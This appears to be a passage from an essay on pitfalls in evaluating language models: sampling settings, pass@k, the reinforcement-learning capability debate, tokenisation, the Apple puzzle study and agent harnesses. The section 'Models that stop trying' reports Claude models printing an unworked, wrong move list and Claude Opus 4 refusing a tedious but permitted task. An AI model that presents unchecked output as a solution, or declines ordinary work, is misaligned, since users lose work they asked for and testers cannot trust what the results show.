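The sum covers the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. Any other temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales them to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 squares these to 0.64 and 0.04, which rescale to about 0.94 and 0.06. A temperature of 2 takes their square roots and gives about 0.67 and 0.33 after rescaling.

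Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, and sampling approaches this as the temperature falls towards zero. Nucleus (top-p) sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 0.9, then samples from that group.

Sampling at a temperature of 1 can ruin an answer through rare mistakes. Suppose that each token has a 0.5 per cent chance of being a mistake from which the answer cannot recover. The chance that a 200-token answer avoids any such mistake is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. At 1,000 tokens it is under 1 per cent. Most of the answers a reader saw would be ruined, even though the model had put 99.5 per cent of its probability on good tokens at every step. If a single bad token accounts for the whole 0.5 per cent, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance of avoiding it for 200 tokens to 99.5 per cent,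 and nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 removes it. Real models are less fragile than this, because they sometimes correct their mistakes.

Lowering the temperature helps only when the right token is already the most likely one. For the six models that favoured "walk" on the car-wash question, greedy decoding would have given that answer every time. A tester who repeated the question might have mistaken the repetition for strong evidence.

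Nucleus sampling can hide a right answer. Suppose the three most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.08, and the right token comes fourth with 0.04. The first three add up to 0.93, so a threshold of 0.9 excludes the right token, and it will not appear no matter how many samples the tester draws.

Greedy decoding also doesn't always give the same output twice. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model continuing a recipe after "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and that order can depend on which other users' requests the server is handling. A tiny rounding difference can make "butter" the more probable word, and the rest of the output may then change. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work in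 which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

### The likeliest string and the likeliest answer

A model can put most of its probability on the correct answer even when its most likely output is wrong. Suppose a wrong answer, always worded the same way, has a probability of 0.30. The correct answer has the other 0.70, split evenly among five phrasings at 0.14 each. A program that returns the most likely string will always return the wrong answer, although a random sample would be right 70 per cent of the time.

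Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most likely string. If the five correct phrasings start with the same token, that token has a probability of 0.70 and greedy decoding goes on to a correct answer. If they start with five different tokens, the 0.70 is split among those tokens, and greedy decoding picks the first token of the wrong answer.

Greedy decoding can also miss the most likely string. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) give an example with two-letter strings, where "ab" has a probability of 0.40 and "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each. (These add up to 0.90, but only the ratios matter here.) Greedy decoding starts with "b", because the two strings that start with "b" have a combined probability of 0.50, and it ends up with a string whose probability is only 0.25.

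### What many samples can measure

Majority voting avoids the problem of phrasing. The tester draws several outputs, extracts the final answer from each and takes the most common one. In the example with five phrasings, voting is right 84 per cent of the time with five samples and 98 per cent with 25. But voting favours the model's most probable answer, even when that answer is wrong. If a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.40 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.60, a vote among 25 samples is right only about 15 per cent of the time.

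In best-of-n ranking, a program scores *n* outputs and returns the one with the highest score. The scores may come from a second model trained to judge answers, or they may be the first model's probability for each whole output, which brings back the problem of split phrasings. The result measures the model and the scorer together. A poor scorer can discard correct answers without the reader knowing that the model produced them.

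The measure called pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If the samples are independent and each is correct with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each independent sample has a probability *p* = 0.02 of being correct, the chance of at least one correct answer in *k* = 100 samples (pass@k) is about 87 per cent. A user who asks once gets a correct answer only one time in fifty, and majority voting will almost always fail if any wrong answer appears much more often than the correct one. Pass@k therefore shows whether repeated sampling can produce a correct answer, but not whether the model or its user could identify it.

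Testers rarely know *p*, so they estimate pass@k from a larger batch of *n* samples. If *c* of them are correct, the usual estimate is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* samples picked at random from the batch are all wrong. With two correct samples out of ten, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78 per cent.

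Pass@k with many samples suits base models, which may answer correctly only now and then because they often lose track of the problem or the required format. The developers' report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) gives this reason for using the measure, and describes frequent formatting errors and large differences between samples. On harder problems, the testers also left out solved examples, since such examples can restrict how long the model reasons.

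Guessing makes pass@k weak evidence on many tests. On a question with four options, ten random guesses include the correct answer 94 per cent of the time. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition that researchers often use to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would find the correct answer within 1,024 tries about 64 per cent of the time, and a model that could rule out some of the numbers would do better. Pass@k is stronger evidence on programming tests, because a randomly guessed program is very unlikely to pass a set of checks.

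### Stronger reasoning without training

Karan and Du tested how much changing only the sampling could improve a model's reasoning. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw whole outputs in proportion to p(**x**)^α, where p(**x**) is the model's probability for the complete output **x** and α is a number above 1. Low temperature applies the power to each token separately. In the example with two-letter strings and α = 2, low temperature gives "a" a weight of 0.40² = 0.16 and "b" a weight of 0.50² = 0.25. Power sampling squares the probability of each complete string before adding them, so "a" has a weight of 0.16 and "b" has 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. Power sampling therefore favours an opening that leads to one very probable output over an opening that leads to several less probable ones.

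Computing these weights exactly would mean going through every possible output, so the method approximates them. It writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything from there. It then keeps the new version **x′** in place of the old version **x** with probability

min{1, [p(**x′**)^α · q(**x** | **x′**)] / [p(**x**)^α · q(**x′** | **x**)]},

where q(**x′** | **x**) is the chance that a rewrite of **x** produces **x′**. After ten such attempts it moves on to the next block. The method never consults the correct answer, so its score is for a single output and not for the best of several.

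For comparison, Karan and Du used versions of the same models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers and training makes the rewarded outputs more probable. The training problems came from the same collection as MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The other two tests in the table are HumanEval, with 164 programming problems, and GPQA Diamond, with 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. All scores are percentages.

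| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
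| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

A tester who sampled Qwen2.5-Math-7B at a temperature of 1 would have concluded that it could solve about half of the MATH500 problems. With power sampling, the same model solved about three-quarters. Lowering the temperature, a standard setting, accounted for 19.4 of the 25.2 percentage points gained. Power sampling added the rest but used nearly nine times as many tokens.

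Power sampling's results against reinforcement learning are less impressive than they look. On MATH500, the Qwen models trained with reinforcement learning still did better. Power sampling beat them on programming, which their training had not prepared them for. Its largest lead, nearly 60 points with Phi-3.5-mini-instruct on HumanEval, was partly because reinforcement learning had made that model worse. The model had also already been trained to follow instructions, so it isn't a base model in the usual sense.

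Favouring probable outputs helps only if they tend to be correct. In the example with five phrasings, setting α to 4, as Karan and Du did, would raise the wrong answer's probability from 0.30 to about 0.81. The gains on their tests show that the model's more probable outputs were usually better. They chose α based on accuracy on MATH500 itself, which would normally inflate the scores, but accuracy was fairly stable for any α of 2 or more.

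### Judging a model by one deterministic output

Joshi and colleagues argue that testers should stop judging models by a single greedy output. That output may be wrong even when the model often answers correctly under sampling, and it may also make a model look reliable when other samples or small changes in wording would expose failures.

Joshi and colleagues had openly available models label reviews and Reddit comments as positive, negative or neutral, or as sarcastic or not, after seeing four or eight solved examples. They compared greedy decoding with a majority vote among 16 samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.7 with a nucleus threshold of 0.9. They call this vote "best-of-16", although it involves no ranking. They report that voting raised accuracy by 8 to 22 points for most models.

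Gains of that size are surprising on such a task. If the answer is a single word, greedy decoding picks the most probable label, and a vote among many samples will usually pick the same one. Voting can do much better only if the model words its labels in several ways or writes something else before them. The paper's reported gains are also inconsistent. The text suggests that LLaMA-3 8B might gain about 20 points on labelling sentiment, but a later chart shows about 6. The caption of the chart for the main accuracy curves contains the word "Placeholder".

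A second experiment asked for news summaries that met requirements on length, content and style. With greedy decoding, LLaMA-3 met all of them 48 per cent of the time. When Joshi and colleagues drew eight summaries and kept the best, the figure rose to 64 per cent. For Mixtral-8×22B it rose from 49 to 68 per cent, and for the much smaller Phi-2 only from 30 to 35. But the program used the same scores to choose the best summary and to grade it, so the result is closer to pass@8 than to what a user without the grading program would get. The gains of 16 points for LLaMA-3 and 19 for Mixtral also don't match the range of 10 to 13 points that the paper's text gives for them.

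The argument about greedy decoding doesn't depend on these experiments, since it follows from the arithmetic of splitting an answer's probability across different phrasings. But the paper is weak evidence of how much greedy decoding hurts performance in practice. Karan and Du's results even point the other way for reasoning problems, where moving towards greedy decoding by lowering the temperature helped a great deal.

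### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Reinforcement learning has greatly improved language models' performance in mathematics and programming. It might teach a model to solve new problems, or it might mostly make the model more likely to give correct answers that it could already produce occasionally. If the second is true, a base model's ordinary score seriously understates what it can do.

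In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning by drawing up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models did better with one sample, but the original models usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 samples per problem.

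They also followed Qwen2.5-7B through one course of training and tested it on 821 mathematics problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The two columns can move in opposite directions because pass@k depends on how success is spread over the problems. A model that solves every problem 20 per cent of the time has a pass@1 of 20 per cent and a pass@10 of 89 per cent. A model that always solves 30 per cent of the problems and never solves the others scores 30 per cent on both. Yue and colleagues found that training moved models partway from the first pattern to the second. They solved more problems nearly every time, but there were also more that they never solved.

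Other evidence supported their view that the trained models were drawing on abilities already in the base model. On the 2024 AIME, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of 30 problems at least once, and its base model solved those 19 and four more. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. They also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions. Its pass@k was consistently well above its base model's, so pass@k can detect new ability.

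Yue and colleagues' abstract nevertheless overstates the result. They tried six training algorithms, and on MATH500 all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at *k* = 256 (96.4 to 97.4 per cent, against 96.2). Three of the six also scored higher than the base model on the 821 problems. The loss of coverage was clearest after long training, and in several of these comparisons it was too small to matter.

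The main objection is that a base model can reach correct answers through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the solutions to the hardest problems each model solved. They judged at least one of the base model's chains of thought to be correct for 24 of 25 problems in a set of school mathematics, and for five of six on the AIME, leaving out a seventh AIME problem as ambiguous. The trained model's figures were similar, at 23 of 25 and four of six.

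One of the solutions printed as correct shows how hard such checking is. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The base model started with a correct equation, added it up wrongly, noticed that its answer was negative and tried again. In its last attempt, it used a total of 1,924 instead of 2,024 and subtracted 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancelled, giving the right answer, 73. The model's method was sound and its self-correction was impressive, but a strict marker would not accept the working.

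In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a sample as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up on the usual pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, up to 1,024 samples. The 2025 problems are the better evidence, because they appeared after the base model's training data had been collected.

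Wen and colleagues could not read that many solutions, so they used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning. They ran it several times on each solution and checked some of its verdicts by hand, but it may still have rated the trained model's solutions higher for their tidier style. The trained model's advantage was also less clear on MATH500 and another set of competition problems, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

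Wen and colleagues also prove that the training makes correct reasoning more probable, as long as correct reasoning leads to correct answers more often than incorrect reasoning does. The proof doesn't settle the dispute, because training can reward a correct chain of thought only after the model has sampled one. It therefore describes how existing reasoning becomes more likely, which is what Yue and colleagues say happens. Wen and colleagues cite better evidence for new ability from another group, whose trained model kept its lead up to 1,024 samples, including on a programming test where guessing is hard.

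The disagreement is partly about what it means for a base model to have an ability. Without a cut-off such as nucleus sampling, every possible text has some probability, so a correct solution is always "in" the model in a trivial sense. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that their base models succeeded within a practical number of samples. But an ability that appears once in 1,000 samples is very different from one that appears every time, and reinforcement learning can turn something close to the first into the second. A claim about capability should therefore state the number of samples and how the correct one was found.

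Karan and Du's results support Yue and colleagues on the narrower question of where the gains come from. If better sampling alone closes most of the gap on MATH500, training could have produced the same scores without teaching the model much new mathematics. But matching scores do not prove that the two methods solve problems in the same way. The dispute was still going in 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* took the opposite side in its title. Most of the studies use models with at most 32 billion parameters because the training is expensive. They leave open whether the much longer training that leading developers can afford adds abilities that no practical amount of sampling would find in the base model.

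## Text encoding and room for intermediate steps

Better prompts and sampling help when a model has the information it needs and enough computation to use it, but sometimes it lacks one or the other. Encoding text into tokens hides the letters in words and the digits in numbers, and a model that has to answer immediately can do only a fixed amount of computation first.

### Letters and digits inside tokens

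Developers usually build a model's list of tokens by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the neighbouring pair that is most frequent in a large sample of text. Common words end up as one token and rarer words as several. The model receives a number for each token, and the number for "berry" does not show that the word contains two r's.

Chat assistants became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues explain that the word may reach a model as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". They compare the failure to a limit of perception rather than of thought, and conclude that it doesn't support strong claims about a model's cognitive capacities. Their account is mostly right, but models do learn a good deal about spelling from training text that includes dictionaries, word games and people spelling out their names. A model that miscounts the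 r's can often spell the word correctly when asked. To answer immediately, it has to recall the letters of three tokens and add 1 + 0 + 2 without writing anything down, so the lack of room for intermediate steps probably contributes to the error.

Numbers caused similar trouble for GPT-3. Its encoding had single tokens for some strings of digits but not others. It might, for example, split 4271 into "42" and "71" but 4272 into "427" and "2". The first token would then stand for 4,200 in one number and 4,270 in the other, which makes it hard to line up columns for addition. Commas break long numbers at the same places every time, and Gwern reported that they improved GPT-3's arithmetic "enormously", so a tester who left them out would have underestimated the model.

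Some later developers removed this cause for numbers. Meta, for example, gave every digit its own token in its first Llama models. For letters, developers have mostly worked around the problem. An English token averages about four characters, so a model that read single characters would need roughly four times as many tokens for the same text. As far as developers have disclosed, the leading models still read larger tokens. Models trained to reason at length usually get the strawberry question right by spelling the word out, which gives each letter its own token, and then counting. An assistant that can run code can use a program to count the letters.

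A correct answer about "strawberry" is now weak evidence that a model can count letters, because the question is famous enough for the answer to appear in training data. An uncommon word or a random string of letters makes a better test. It is less clear how often current models still get such questions wrong when they have to answer without intermediate steps.

### What one pass through the model can compute

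A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. A model with 80 layers must therefore do all its work before the first word of its answer in 80 successive stages, however hard the question is. It can do many calculations in parallel within a layer, but a long enough chain of calculations that each depend on the previous one will not fit unless the model has learned a shortcut.

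Writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit. After the model writes a token, the software feeds it into the bottom layer, so the next pass can start from an intermediate result. Two hundred tokens of working allow up to 200 × 80 = 16,000 layers in sequence. Only the written token passes from the top layer back to the bottom, so the model gains most when it writes down the results it will need.

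In one logic puzzle, Ann tells the truth, Ben says Ann lies, Cara says Ben tells the truth, and Dan says Cara lies. The question is whether Dan tells the truth. The puzzle is easy to solve step by step. Ben is wrong about Ann, so he lies. Cara says Ben tells the truth, so she lies too. Dan says Cara lies, so he tells the truth. Each step needs only the last result and one more statement from the puzzle.

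Without the intermediate steps, the model has to combine all the sentences at once. The answer depends on whether the word "lies" occurs an odd or an even number of times, so a model that misses a single sentence does no better than guessing, and its partial progress doesn't show in the score. The theoretical limit explains why the model will eventually fail as the chain grows, but it does not by itself explain a failure on four people, because a network with dozens of layers could in principle handle a chain that short in one pass.

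### BIG-Bench Hard

Puzzles of this type make up "Web of Lies", one of 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, which Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and Google published in 2022. They started with BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that researchers had contributed for testing language models, and kept tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater. The other tasks include multi-step arithmetic, sorting words, spotting sarcasm and keeping track of objects that people swap.

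Suzgun and colleagues tested Google's PaLM and two OpenAI models, InstructGPT and Codex, with three solved examples in every prompt. In one version the examples gave only the answers, as in earlier tests, and in the other they also gave the reasoning, which led the models to write out their own. Codex's average score rose from about 57 per cent with answers only to 74 per cent with reasoning, compared with 68 per cent for the average human rater. With reasoning, PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks and Codex on 17.

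On Web of Lies, PaLM scored about 50 per cent at every size when it gave only the answer, which is what guessing would achieve. When it wrote out its reasoning, its score rose with size, from about 45 per cent for the smallest version to nearly 100 per cent for the largest.

The scaling curve was flat because the prompt gave the models no room to write out intermediate steps. Size mattered too, since written reasoning did not help the smallest version. Someone who had seen only the flat curve would probably have predicted that a still larger model would fail as well. A flat curve therefore shows that larger models do no better with that prompt, and a claim about the task needs at least one other curve, from a prompt that lets the models write out their steps. Most leading models now reason in writing without being told to, and by 2025 models did so well on BIG-Bench Hard that Google DeepMind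 published a harder replacement.

### Apple's four puzzles

Models still fail at some tasks even when they have room to work. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models suffer a "complete accuracy collapse" once puzzles pass a certain size. They used puzzles because they could make them larger without changing the rules and could check every move with a program.

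In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to change sides without moving backwards. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

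| Puzzle | Size *n* | Fewest moves | Where accuracy had roughly collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | discs | 2ⁿ − 1 | 8 or 9 discs (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | checkers of each colour | (*n* + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | actor–agent pairs | no single formula | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | blocks | roughly proportional to *n* | 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

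The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues drew 25 samples per puzzle and counted a solution as a failure if it contained a single wrong move. Models without extended reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models on the easiest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds failed on the largest ones, however many samples they had.

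Two further results seemed to point to a limit in the models themselves, beyond the difficulty of the puzzles. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write less reasoning, although most were far below their token limits. When the prompt included a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Gary Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating to LLMs" in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, a post on the blog of the computing magazine CACM.

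### How long a solution has to be

To move a stack of *n* discs, the solver has to move the top *n* − 1 discs out of the way, move the largest disc, and then move the others back on top. If M(*n*) is the smallest number of moves, then M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1. Since M(1) = 1, this gives M(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1. Each added disc roughly doubles the list of moves, and 15 discs need 32,767.

A move takes about ten tokens in the format that Shojaee and colleagues required. The last two columns below show the chance of a list of moves with no errors if the model gets each move right 99 or 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

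| Discs | Moves | Tokens | Perfect list at 99% | Perfect list at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | almost 0 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The answer for 13 discs doesn't fit within a limit of 64,000 tokens, even if the model uses none of them for reasoning. No model could have passed at 15 discs, so a failure there isn't evidence of poor reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed puzzles with more than 12 discs. But the answer for eight discs needs only about 2,550 tokens, a twenty-fifth of the limit, so the limit cannot explain the collapse there.

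The table also shows that a score can collapse suddenly without a sudden change in the model. With a constant error rate of one per cent per move, the score falls from 73 per cent at five discs to 8 per cent at eight. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 per cent of its eight-disc attempts, which corresponds to about 99.3 per cent accuracy per move. At the same accuracy it would solve nine discs about 3 per cent of the time, so 25 attempts would quite often all fail. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) likewise uses compounding errors to connect the length of a puzzle's solution with how well such models can learn it.

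A constant error rate doesn't explain all the results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve. If only the number of moves mattered, the first mistake should come at about the same point in both. Random sampling isn't the main cause of the errors either. When Shojaee and colleagues ran R1 at temperature zero, it already failed completely at eight discs. In Blocks World, temperature zero produced a false negative, because R1 solved none of the four-block puzzles at that setting but 44.1 per cent of them with ordinary sampling.

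### Models that stop trying

Lawrence Chan repeated part of the Tower of Hanoi experiment for the essay *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. With nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, give the correct algorithm, and then print a wrong list of moves without working it out. The newer Claude Opus 4, in its chat app, regularly refused to try. Chan saw this as a sensible response to a tedious request and a simple explanation for why the models wrote less on larger puzzles.

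Shojaee and colleagues reply that with ten discs the first mistake usually comes within about 100 moves, long before the model runs out of space. This rules out a cut-off but not the behaviour Chan saw, because a list written without working through the moves will also go wrong early. Their filter wouldn't have caught such lists, because it kept every answer in the requested format. The objection is weaker at eight discs, because Chan reported this behaviour only from nine discs, by which point models were already failing most of the time.

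Chan also argues that supplying the algorithm didn't help because the models already knew it and had trouble carrying it out hundreds of times without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues answer that supplying an algorithm made no difference in Checker Jumping either, a less familiar puzzle with a much shorter solution. But the method they supplied there is a trial-and-error search that backs out of dead ends. Following it could take far more steps than the 24 moves of the solution, so this was a poor test of whether models can simply execute prescribed steps.

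### The reply that began as a joke

The most widely shared rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. The paper argued that the Apple team had mistaken limits on output for failures of reasoning. It quoted a model that broke off a Tower of Hanoi solution "to avoid making this too long" and pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible to solve.

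Lawsen's original calculation of the token limit was wrong. It assumed that a model prints the complete list of moves so far at every step, so that the number of tokens grows with the square of the number of moves. A 64,000-token limit would then stop a model at six or seven discs, which seemed to explain the collapse. In practice the models went straight to the final list, which reaches the limit at twelve discs. Lawsen also gave the wrong figure for tokens per move. In the revised version, Lawsen admits both errors and accepts that most models failed well before the limit. Lawsen now argues that models choose to stop early, but supports this with only a few quoted outputs and no count of how often it happened.

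Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. He reports "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, but doesn't give the number of trials and admits that there were too few for firm statistics. A program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so a model may have memorized it. The test shows that the models could state the method, but not that they could carry it out by hand, which is what Shojaee and colleagues say they wanted to measure and why they allowed no tools. A system that can run its own code would solve 15 discs easily.

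Lawsen later explained that the paper was meant as satire. According to the essay quoted in Kellogg's *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (2025), a researcher had told Lawsen that real conference submissions are often of about this quality. Many readers took the paper seriously. Shin (2025) cited it as work by Anthropic researchers in a journal-club post, also called *The Illusion of Thinking*, and had to publish a correction. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus used the joke and its mathematical errors to argue that the Apple result "still looks to be basically correct". But Lawsen's objection about river crossings was still sound.

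### Impossible and possible river crossings

River Crossing can be solved for up to three pairs with a boat that holds two, up to five pairs with a boat that holds three, and any number of pairs with a boat that holds four or more. The Apple paper stated that it used a boat for three with all the larger groups. If so, every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible, and the models scored zero for not solving them. One reader of Chan's essay noticed that the paper's appendix might mean that a larger boat was used for these puzzles, and Chan agreed that this was possible. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs from their revision. They explained that a boat for four changes the structure of the puzzle, but did not say outright whether the original puzzles could be solved.

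They also pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves. This is the better evidence, but Chan found that Claude models did much better on the same puzzle under its traditional names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals". Sometimes the models gave the right answer even though their reasoning had not reached it. This suggests that they remembered a published solution, so the finding supports the Apple team's doubts about reasoning as much as it weakens them. The wording with actors and agents made the models look worse at the puzzle, but it may have been a better test of whether they could work it out.

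In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river-crossing puzzles, and ran each one ten times. The model had little trouble when the boat held two, even on the three-pair puzzle that other models had failed. It also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It did worst when the boat held three and there were four or, especially, five pairs to move, because few sequences of moves solve those puzzles.

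With 100 pairs and a boat for four, the model only had to find and repeat one simple routine, in which one pair ferries each of the others across in turn. This takes 197 crossings. The result still shows that a model could write nearly 200 correct moves, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

### What survives

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tested whether long answers explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position, asked for the next few moves, and then started a new request from the resulting position. No single answer had to be long, but the model still failed consistently from about eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They started to struggle at four discs and often moved the same discs back and forth without breaking a rule.

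This is good evidence that the output limit isn't the main cause, though it comes from one model and ten trials per size. Errors can still compound, since a complete solution for eight discs needs at least 255 legal moves across all the requests. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute the failures partly to cognitive limits, but a small, constant error rate could produce much of the decline.

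*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the token limit. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models on the Tower of Hanoi with a limit of 30,000 tokens, enough for the moves of an 11-disc solution. No answer reached the limit. This rules out truncation by the software, but not the possibility that a model gave up early.

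The evidence supports a narrower claim than the Apple paper's title. Several reasoning models of early 2025, working without tools, could not reliably write out a few hundred correct moves of a procedure they could describe, even with plenty of tokens left. Some also failed a solvable 11-move puzzle. These were real limits under those conditions, and they gave reason to doubt that such a model could carry out a long procedure by hand. The failures on Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 discs are not evidence of such limits, nor are the failures on river crossings with six or more pairs and a three-person boat. The failures with nine to 12 discs include both mistakes and cases where the model declined to write out all the moves.

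These failures were never good evidence of a fundamental barrier. Chan admits that he or she would almost certainly make an error writing out the 1,023 moves for ten discs, and would write a program instead. Chan points out that, by the Apple paper's logic, this would rule out general reasoning in Chan too. Later results have not settled whether such a barrier exists. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that reasoning models later won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that researchers at the Santa Fe Institute then found models using superficial shortcuts to solve visual puzzles designed to test reasoning. An Olympiad proof requires more insight than the Tower of Hanoi but far fewer mechanical steps, so a medal doesn't show that a model can now write out 255 moves without an error.

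## Agent tests with small budgets, poor tools or faulty scoring

The puzzle tests mostly asked for one long written answer, without tools. Many newer tests run the model as an agent, which works through a task in many steps by running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. This removes some of the old causes of failure, since an agent can write a program instead of listing a thousand moves itself. But the result now also depends on the tools, the harness, the token budget and the scorer, any of which can cause new failures.

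### The parts of an agent test

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to the full prompt, printed in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can reason in writing and run Python code through the harness, which adds the output to the conversation. To finish, the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns none.

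A model that knows how to solve a problem can still fail it because of the test's limits on tools, time and tokens. The Python tool keeps nothing between calls, so code that relies on an earlier result will crash. The tool also stops any calculation that runs longer than 30 seconds, and the scorer applies the same limit to the submitted function, so a correct but slow method fails. The harness forces the model to submit an answer at 660,000 tokens and ends the conversation at 1,000,000. The prompt warns the model about all of this, but a model that forgets a warning can score zero even if it understands the mathematics.

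Token budgets are also smaller than they look, because input usually counts as well as output. At each step the harness sends the model the conversation so far. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the harness counts the whole conversation every time, 100 steps use

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5.05 million tokens,

although the conversation itself is only 100,000 tokens long. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total. Some harnesses slow this growth through compaction, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the older part of the conversation.

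Tools and step limits can greatly affect a model's score. *Proof of Time* (2026), a test of how well models judge scientific ideas, compared models' immediate answers with answers from agents that could search a fixed collection of evidence. On one group of tasks, accuracy was almost zero for the immediate answers and about two-thirds for the agents. Raising the limit on messages from 15 to 30 and then 50 also helped most models, but Claude models gained the most and GPT models levelled off sooner. A limit of 15 would therefore have lowered some developers' scores more than others'.

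### How much a larger budget adds

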